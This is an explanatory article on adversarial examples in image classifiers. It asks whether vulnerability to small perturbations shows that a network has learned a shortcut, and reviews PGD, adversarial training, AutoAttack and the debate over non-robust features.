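# Adversarial Vulnerability as Evidence That a Model Has Learned an Unintended Solution

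## What the diagnostic claims and how it could be tested

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine-learning model to give wrong answers after a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. In late 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a neural network that labels ordinary photographs accurately can fail on altered copies that people cannot tell from the originals. Much of the work since then concerns security, because an attacker could exploit such failures. Another line of work treats them as evidence that the model solves its task in a way its designers did not intend.

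In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe a well-known test of GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They shifted the pixel values of one photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet had correctly labelled the original a panda, but it labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. From results of this kind, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers had not learned the concepts that determine the right label, and had instead built a "Potemkin village" that holds up on naturally occurring data but turns out to be a fake elsewhere. The argument is that whatever people use to recognize the panda survived the change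 and the network's answer did not, so the network must be using something else.

### Intended solutions and shortcuts

A toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows what that "something else" might be. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it had learned to use the shapes' positions, so its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

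At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, classify by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three pass a test set with the same layout, so such a test cannot show which one the model learned. Randomizing the size of the shapes makes the pixel-counting rule fail, and moving them makes the location rule fail. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by the data they work on. Some rules fit only the training data. Others also work on new data from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., data), and a few of those also work on data that differ systematically from it (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., data). A shortcut works on i.i.d. data but fails on o.o.d. data. The intended solution, the rule that the designers want the model to learn, works on both. In the toy case, shape is a core feature, one that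 determines the correct label, while location is a spurious feature, one that only correlates with the label in the data at hand.

The same pattern occurs outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

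They also point out that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the star and moon pictures favours shape over location. Calling location a shortcut is therefore a claim about the designers' purpose as well as about the network, so any test for shortcuts needs information about that purpose.

### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a more exact definition of an adversarial example. It applies to a classifier that scores every class and picks the class with the highest score. Let x be an image that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. Another valid image z is an adversarial example for x if a class other than c has the highest score at z and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The distance is a norm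 of the change from x to z. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, every pixel value may change by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The budget is a proxy for the human judgement that the correct answer has stayed the same, and it can be a bad proxy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey. A model's failure on a grey image is not evidence that it learned a shortcut. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection, that a simple detection program can easily spot images attacked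 at 8/255. This matters to someone defending a system but much less to the diagnostic, which requires only that the correct label has not changed.

The usual way to search for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, θ is the model's parameters, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the edge of that range. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single such step, of size ε, on the panda image.

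Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the search for the most damaging permitted change δ, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images changed this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The same wide architecture with ordinary training got 95.2% of clean images right.

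The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper estimate, because a better attack might make the model misclassify more images. Croce and Hein found two reasons why PGD often overestimates robustness. Its step size is fixed, and the usual loss provides almost no gradient when the model is extremely confident. For one published defence, dividing the model's scores by a constant changed none of its answers but made PGD far more effective. This is an example of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though the model isn't robust.

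Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 models. They recommend it as a minimal test, and it remains in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it for its fixed settings and diverse attacks.

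### Three versions of the link

Writers connect vulnerability with shortcuts in different ways. Some say that shortcuts cause vulnerability. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, discuss reading-comprehension models that fail when someone adds distracting text to a passage, and say that the models' dependence on superficial patterns "inevitably" makes them vulnerable. Geirhos and colleagues more cautiously interpret adversarial examples as "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning.

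The diagnostic requires the opposite inference, from vulnerability to shortcuts. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares attacked models to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Menet, Gagnon and colleagues (2018), in *Spartan Networks*, turn the comparison into a deduction. Models classify untouched images well and attacked images badly, while people, given enough time, still classify the attacked images correctly. They conclude that models focus on features that are not essential to the true class and differ from the ones people learn.

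The observations do not establish the conclusion. They show that the model's answer depends on something that does not affect people's answers, but not how much this contributes to the model's correct answers on unmodified images. Relying on a shortcut means using it to get those correct answers, as the star-and-moon network used location every time it was right. A network could in principle recognize pandas mostly by their shape and still be sensitive to something else that an attacker can alter enough to change its answer. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute vulnerability mainly to the way many tiny changes add up across the pixels of an image, which could happen in a model without any shortcut. Mądry and colleagues claim only that current models do not learn the underlying concepts "in a robust manner", which could also be true of a model that had learned the right concept badly.

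Another version of the claim attributes several model failures to a common cause. In *Be Persistent* (2024), Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie trace adversarial vulnerability, failures under domain shift and unfair bias to shortcut learning, and hope that a single remedy can address all three. Their two main case studies concern training data deliberately made unlearnable and models with a gender bias; for adversarial examples they rely on Geirhos and colleagues. Shortcuts and vulnerability might instead both result from a training procedure that rewards any pattern that reduces average error. They would then tend to occur together, but curing one would not necessarily cure the other.

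Even if every shortcut caused vulnerability, vulnerability would not be enough to diagnose a shortcut, because models without shortcuts might be vulnerable too. Similarly, measles causes fever, but fever is a poor sign of measles on a ward where every patient has a fever.

### A definition that lets the diagnostic fail

Some of the apparent support for the diagnostic comes from how researchers define their terms. Du and colleagues define shortcut learning as heavy reliance on "non-robust features", which they describe as features that fail on o.o.d. data and are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly refer to "simple, non-robust decision rules" in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, attributes vulnerability primarily to over-reliance on non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict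 the label but whose link to it can be reversed by a small perturbation. It does not call these features shortcuts, but a reader who applies Du and colleagues' definition will find the diagnostic confirmed by definition, without any experiment.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions of a shortcut feature, based on failure under distribution shift, lack of a causal connection to the label, and adversarial brittleness. They regard the three as complementary, but the three are not complementary for testing the diagnostic, because defining shortcuts by brittleness makes it true by definition that vulnerable models use them.

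Li and colleagues' own definition does not rely on brittleness, but it has a different problem. It compares two features using pairs of inputs on which they conflict. Suppose the task is to say whether a coloured digit is below 5. Colour is a shortcut relative to the digit if the model separates pictures that differ only in colour but groups together pictures that share a colour and differ in the digit group. This is a sensible way to compare two named features. But they also prove that, if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut feature relative to it. If the existence of such a feature were enough to meet the condition, every imperfect model would meet it, and no sign of it could be wrong.

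The definition by distribution shift is the most useful one, but it needs a restriction. Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as tests on "model-specific worst-case o.o.d. data". If failing an attack counted as an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) failure, the argument would be circular again. From here on, a shortcut means a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when an incidental correlation is broken. The break must be chosen in advance, not by searching for the model's weak points.

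Researchers can check for shortcuts in this sense without adversarial attacks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) pasted a patch into a growing fraction of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, then put the same patch on test pictures of ships. As the fraction rose, the models mistook more of the patched ships for dogs and became less accurate on dogs without the patch. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) similarly added cues to four image datasets and measured how much models relied on them by the gap in performance.

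*UNMASK* (2026) offers a statistical screen for text, where the cues are already in the data. It takes the examples that contain a cue but whose correct label is not the cue's usual one, measures how often the model predicts the usual label anyway, and tests whether that rate is higher than when the cue is absent.

### The two-by-two table and the likelihood ratio

With the two properties measured separately, the diagnostic becomes a claim about how models fall into four cells.

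| | Relies on a shortcut | Does not rely on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable** | a: correct detection | b: false alarm |
| **Not vulnerable** | c: missed shortcut | d: correct clearance |

Cells b and c may both contain models. Any cause of vulnerability other than shortcuts puts models in b. A model that learned the location rule could fall in c, because moving a star from one corner to another requires large changes to many pixels, and a small perturbation may not be able to exploit the rule.

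The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the sign. It is the probability of vulnerability in models that rely on a shortcut divided by its probability in models that do not, or [a/(a+c)] / [b/(b+d)] in the table. Multiplying the prior odds that a model relies on a shortcut by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. For example, a ratio of 5 turns even odds into five to one, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

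The simplest form of the diagnostic has trouble with standardly trained networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, includes a standardly trained CIFAR-10 network for reference. In April 2026 the table gave it 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The top entry, an adversarially trained network that used 300 million additional synthetic images, had 93.68% and 73.71%. Results on ImageNet are similar. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with DeiT-S, a Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Without adversarial training, both fell to 0.0% accuracy at 4/255. If practically every standardly trained network is vulnerable at the usual budgets, then so are those that learned the intended solution, if there are any. The probability of vulnerability is then close to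 1 whether a network learned the intended solution or an unintended one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1.

A defender of the diagnostic can answer that all these networks rely on shortcuts, so the sign is right every time. That may be true, but with no sound networks to compare against, the right-hand column of the table would be empty and the ratio would have no denominator. The belief that all the networks rely on shortcuts would then have to rest on other evidence. The sign also could not distinguish a bad network from a worse one.

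The degree of a model's vulnerability may be informative in a way that merely knowing it is vulnerable is not. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, roughly a quarter of one brightness step, ResNet-50 still classified 17.8% of its images correctly and DeiT-S 22.1%. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports a wider spread at the same budget, with 55.4% for one Transformer and at most 30.0% for the convolutional networks, although all the models fell to about 0% at 0.01.

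The choice of budget can even change which model appears more robust. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, argue that two earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether Transformers are more robust because they used different budgets. They prefer a robustness curve. For each image, they search for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, and they plot accuracy against budget.

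A curve can shift for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, though. When Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 adversarially, its accuracy fell from 17.9% to 9.1% on ObjectNet, which varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects, but rose from 7.4% to 13.2% on images with altered textures. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell, from 75.9% to 66.1%, so the ObjectNet drop does not measure shortcut reliance alone. Still, the results show that a model can become more robust to attack while becoming less robust to some other changes.

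The fairest test of the diagnostic would compare networks that have the same architecture, training method and amount of data, and differ only in whether their training images contain a planted cue. If the networks that learn the cue reliably fail at smaller perturbation budgets than the networks trained without it, a threshold on the curve of robust accuracy against budget could have a likelihood ratio well above 1 for that kind of cue. If the curves coincide, vulnerability provides no evidence about whether a network has learned the cue, even when robust accuracy is low in both groups.

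## Predictive patterns that small changes can reverse

The diagnostic needs evidence that networks classify ordinary pictures using the same patterns that attacks alter. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tried to supply that evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and their experiments are the strongest case for the diagnostic. They argue that common image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so networks learn these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attack succeeds by reversing them.

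Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, came close to this view a year earlier. They found the directions in image space along which a network's decision boundary curves most, then removed everything else from the images. Keeping a fairly small number of these directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy, and the perturbations found by standard attacks lay largely in the same directions. They also shrank ImageNet images from 227 pixels a side to 100 and enlarged them again, which removes some of the directions. Perturbations that had changed the network's prediction on every image now did so on only 42%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 57.8% to 48.1%. Making the perturbations ten times as large, which still left them mostly imperceptible, raised their success rate back to 88%.

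### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the pictured object is, rescaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

which means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if the link survives the worst permitted change δ to each image:

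E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature clearly predicts the label on unmodified images, but it is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. This means an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described a small mathematical model in which such a feature arises. A fair coin toss sets the label y to +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a rule that follows the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three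 standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the opposite label, so a rule that follows the average is right 99.87% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1. Shifting every feature by 0.06 against the label moves the mean of the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the rule that uses this average is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the shift cannot change its sign, and a rule that follows its sign is still right 95% of the time. Under the definitions above, the attack changes the rescaled average's usefulness from about 0.95 to −0.95, while the strong feature's usefulness falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

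Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier for this data with an error rate of at most δ on clean inputs is right on at most 19δ of the attacked ones. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and 96% allows at most 76%. The factor of 19 is 95 divided by 5. In clean data, the strong feature contradicts the label 5% of the time, while the weak features still favour the label. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, which the strong feature contradicts 95% of the time. A classifier cannot distinguish an attacked input with this conflict between features from a clean input with the same conflict and the opposite label. If it gets one right, it gets the other wrong, and the conflict is 19 times as common in attacked inputs as in clean ones.

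The label generates all 10,001 features in this model, so none is spurious, and their links to the label hold in every fresh sample, however large. The most accurate classifier possible uses the weak features and is almost completely vulnerable. It would be a mistake to infer from its failure under attack that it had learned a shortcut, because the data contain no incidental correlation for it to use.

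In the toy model, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, but this may not be true of photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* presents evidence that different classes in real image datasets are well separated, and proves that a function whose output changes slowly near each image could then be both accurate and robust. The paper attributes the observed trade-off to the limits of current training methods. This weakens the toy model as a prediction about photographs, but it doesn't justify inferring a shortcut from vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss still produces an accurate, vulnerable one, because a feature that a small change can reverse also predicts the label.

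### Training sets built to isolate one kind of feature

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features by changing the training data while keeping the training procedure the same. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50.

Their first dataset is meant to keep only robust features. To build it, they adversarially trained a network, limiting perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. This robust network's last layer before the output represents each picture as a list of numbers, which are the features the network uses. For each training picture x, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its list nearly matched the list for x, then gave the result x's label. Anything in the random picture that the robust network does not respond to has no systematic link to that label, so it should be useless for training. They then trained a new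 network on these pictures without attacks and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a network trained without attacks in place of the robust one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
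| Standard, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The same ordinary training method produced a fairly robust network on one set of images and a completely vulnerable one on another, so vulnerability depends at least partly on the data.

The other construction is the one that made the paper famous. It goes in the opposite direction and leaves only non-robust features to link a picture to its label:

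1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class other than by looking at the picture. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Use PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to change the picture slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the changed picture with the target class. To a person it looks like an ordinary cat that somebody has mislabelled as a deer.
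5. Train a new network from scratch on the mislabelled pictures, and test it on the original test pictures with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly after training with random targets and 43.7% after training with next-class targets, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations therefore did more than exploit accidents of the first network. If they had only done that, the new network would have learned nothing useful about real deer.

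The next-class result is the stronger evidence of the two because everything a person can see in that training set points consistently to the wrong label. A network that learned from visible content would therefore call real cats deer and score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2%. When they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, a network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%. Robust networks apparently have few predictive patterns that an attack can copy into a picture with small changes.

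They also tested the new networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of pictures that other researchers later collected to imitate the original test set. Most classifiers do somewhat worse on it. The new networks scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (next-class targets), a smaller drop than usual, so the patterns are not an accident of one much-used test set.

This account also explains transfer, where an attack built on one model works on another. Networks trained on similar data tend to find the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network reverses it for the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class pictures they had made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those pictures, the more often attacks built on ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks with that architecture.

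So standard attacks on standard classifiers pick up patterns that help classify untouched pictures. It is harder to say how much of a normal network's 95% accuracy depends on them. The 43.7% comes from a network trained on pictures in which the patterns were as strong as 100 steps of optimization could make them and the visible evidence was arranged to mislead. That result shows that the patterns can be enough for fair accuracy, but in ordinary training visible features also point to the right label, so a network might rely on the patterns much less.

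### Imperceptible patterns planted on purpose

When somebody plants a pattern, there is no doubt about whether the network relies on it. People who do not want others to train on their pictures can add a faint perturbation to each picture before publishing it, and a network trained on the result does badly on clean pictures. Several methods for making these perturbations existed, some taking hours of computation, and it was unclear why they all worked. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the perturbations were almost linearly separable by class, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values for each class is enough to tell them apart. A linear model fitted the perturbations from existing methods with 91.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the CIFAR-10 pictures themselves.

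They then made patterns solely to have this property. They assigned each class to a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around each corner, spread each coordinate of a point over a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and scaled the result down to about 6 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. They added a different pattern from the matching class to each training picture. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures classified 13.5% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 94.7% after training on clean ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same architecture's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%.

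The networks mostly failed to learn the features a person would use to recognize a cat or a truck, although the pictures still contained all of them. Poisoning a single class reduced accuracy on that class to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine was 94.7%. But clean examples of the same classes protect a network. When 80% of the training pictures carried patterns and the rest were clean, accuracy was 86.3%, practically the same as after training on the clean fifth alone (86.5%).

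These patterns are shortcuts in the strict sense needed here. Their link to the label is incidental by construction, and testing on clean pictures breaks it without any search for the network's weak points. Relying on them should also make a network easy to attack on pictures that carry them, because replacing one class's pattern with another's requires a change at most twice the size of the pattern.

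The patterns in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are also faint, but their link to the labels is not incidental. Nobody planted them, and they still predict the labels of clean test pictures. Yu and colleagues show that networks readily use faint patterns that are predictive enough. This makes it more plausible that networks use the natural ones too, but it doesn't settle whether the natural ones are shortcuts.

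### Attacks that carry nothing useful

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, and their replies. Nakkiran's comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), matters most for the diagnostic. He built adversarial examples from which a new network can learn almost nothing about the real classes.

His method adds a term to the usual attack. Let f be the network under attack, and let f₁ to f₁₀ be ten others that he trained on the same task from different random starting points. The attack looks for a small change that minimizes

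L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f towards the target class, and the second keeps the ten other networks at the correct answer y. Any pattern that most networks use to recognize the target class would raise the second term, so the attack has to find a weakness specific to f. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD fooled f 99.6% of the time, and the same pictures fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attack fooled f 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, so it found a weakness specific to f for almost every picture.

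He then repeated the next-class experiment with these pictures. The new network gave the correct label for 2.5% of the test pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from what people can see. A network trained on ordinary PGD pictures gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4%, so it too had learned more from the visible content than from the faint pattern. In the original experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a different budget and a larger network and got the opposite result, with 43.7% correct labels and 16.2% shifted ones. Whether a network relies more on the faint pattern or the visible content therefore depends on the details of the attack and the training.

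Nakkiran's other example is a task with no faint patterns to exploit. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight random noise on each pixel, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear rule based on overall brightness withstands any ℓ∞ attack up to 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test picture, though it had been robust after a single pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its answer sharply between nearly identical pictures, which made it fragile almost everywhere.

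This is a clear false alarm for the diagnostic, because the fully trained network is extremely vulnerable even though brightness is the intended solution and the only thing in the pictures that predicts the label. In their reply in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out that standard networks trained on these pictures do not become vulnerable without label noise or overfitting. The vulnerable and robust networks thus have the same features available but differ in how closely they fit errors in the labels. Other causes unrelated to shortcuts may work in a similar way, such as superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

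Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's examples but say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They distinguish being sensitive to a pattern from relying on it. A network may be sensitive to a pattern that is useless for real pictures, which is a bug that better training could remove. But if an attack reverses a pattern that the network relies on for its correct answers, fixing bugs will not be enough. They maintain that standard attacks often reverse patterns of this second kind. They also note that a new network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations, which do not transfer, learns nothing useful, as their account of transfer would predict.

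That is a fair defence of their thesis, but it leaves the diagnostic weaker. Vulnerability alone is compatible with either case, and Nakkiran found both kinds of attack against the same network. Testing whether a perturbation transfers to other networks gives better evidence of whether it uses a predictive pattern they have also learned. But transfer doesn't show whether that pattern is spurious, because networks trained on the same data would share both genuine regularities and shortcuts.

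#### Did the perturbations teach what they seemed to teach?

Other comments questioned whether the relabelling experiment had isolated non-robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that visible features still helped predict the new labels. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Under random relabelling, the feature is at first unrelated to the label, but the attack shifts it slightly towards the new label in every picture, which creates a faint correlation that a network could learn. To test this, Goh took ten features from a linear model that was provably robust to small changes and trained a linear classifier on those alone. Trained on the random-target pictures, it reached 23.5% on the real test set, so robust features explain a substantial part of the original 63.3%, perhaps more than this simple classifier could detect.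 Trained on the next-class pictures, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the original 43.7% is stronger evidence of learning from non-robust features than the 63.3%.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the training set, and kept only the 18,768 images it labelled incorrectly. A new network trained only on these images and their incorrect labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace concludes that the original experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network's outputs pass on what it has learned to another. Even incorrect labels can carry this information. For example, a network may label a horse on grass as a frog because it has learned to associate green backgrounds,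 which people can easily see, with frogs.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did mean that the first network passes on features, and that it can pass on useful features only if it has some. Their better argument uses Nakkiran's images, whose labels also agree with the first network's outputs. A new network trained on those images learned nothing useful, so agreement with a trained network's outputs is not sufficient, and the content of the perturbation matters. Wallace's result still means that good test accuracy after training on wrong labels does not by itself show that the useful pattern was invisible.

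The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is also too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one meets it. In the toy model, one such mixture combines equal parts of the strong feature x₁ and a noise feature that is unrelated to the label, varies naturally by only 0.01, and is rescaled to variance 1. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it from x₁, but an attack of size 0.06 can lower this to about −3.6, nearly all of it through the noise. Similarly, a network that recognized pandas by their shape and was also sensitive to irrelevant noise would meet the definition without relying on any unintended pattern. Goh and Engstrom and colleagues agree that the next-class experiment excludes this possibility for the patterns it found. An attack on such a mixture would alter only the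 useless part, so a network trained on the altered pictures would do badly on real ones. The support for predictive, fragile patterns in CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the experiment.

### Other ways of learning from the same pictures

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that the findings so far all concern supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled pictures. They propose that a feature is truly useful only if networks can also learn from it in other ways. They tried three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

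Li and colleagues used the first construction above to make a robust version of CIFAR-10 from a robust network and a non-robust version from a standard network. They trained networks on each version by all four methods, fitted a linear classifier to the resulting internal descriptions, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version, although supervised learning still worked well on the latter. They conclude that the non-robust patterns are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only within one way of learning.

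Conversely, patterns extracted from a contrastively trained network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under supervised learning. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. For example, an attack on the contrastive objective reduced a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a direct attack on classification reduced it to 0.8%. The separation between learning methods is partial, because a simplified form of the contrastive attack reduced accuracy to 33.2%.

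Li and colleagues also re-examined the claim that robust features alone make a network robust. Their supervised networks, trained on images rebuilt from a robust network, kept about 19% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, slightly below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. They also rebuilt the images from a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks and attacked the new networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was poor whatever the learning method, including 3.5% for supervised learning and 0.23% for contrastive learning. The data evidently influence robustness, but training on robust features alone does not ensure it.

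Li and colleagues changed the training objective but left the link between pattern and label as it was, so their result does not show that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts in the sense of rules that fail when an incidental correlation is broken. There is no particular reason for a method that doesn't use labels to preserve a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. However, the robust features also came from a supervised network, and they did carry over to the other methods. This difference suggests that the non-robust patterns are narrower and reflect the labelling task more than the general structure of the pictures.

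### Whether an invisible pattern is an unintended one

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers what such patterns might be. They could be real regularities that people happen not to perceive, in which case a network that uses them has discovered something. They could also be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the data and the system that processes them. Buckner compares artefacts to lens flare in a photograph, which comes from the way light meets the camera, not from an object in the scene or a defect in the lens. A viewer who doesn't know this may mistake the flare for an object in the sky, but understanding how it forms makes it possible to work out where the sun was. Buckner concludes that discarding such patterns has drawbacks and that using them naively is dangerous, so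 researchers need a theory of where they come from.

The experiments give some evidence about whether the patterns are real regularities or artefacts. The test pictures in the next-class experiment were unaltered, so they must have contained something that matched what the networks learned from the perturbations. The patterns therefore cannot be mere noise in one network. Several architectures learned them, which counts against an artefact of a single design. However, the patterns work poorly under other methods of learning, which suggests that they depend on how the network was trained. Success on fresh test data cannot distinguish a real regularity from an artefact, because both would persist in new pictures collected and processed in the same way.

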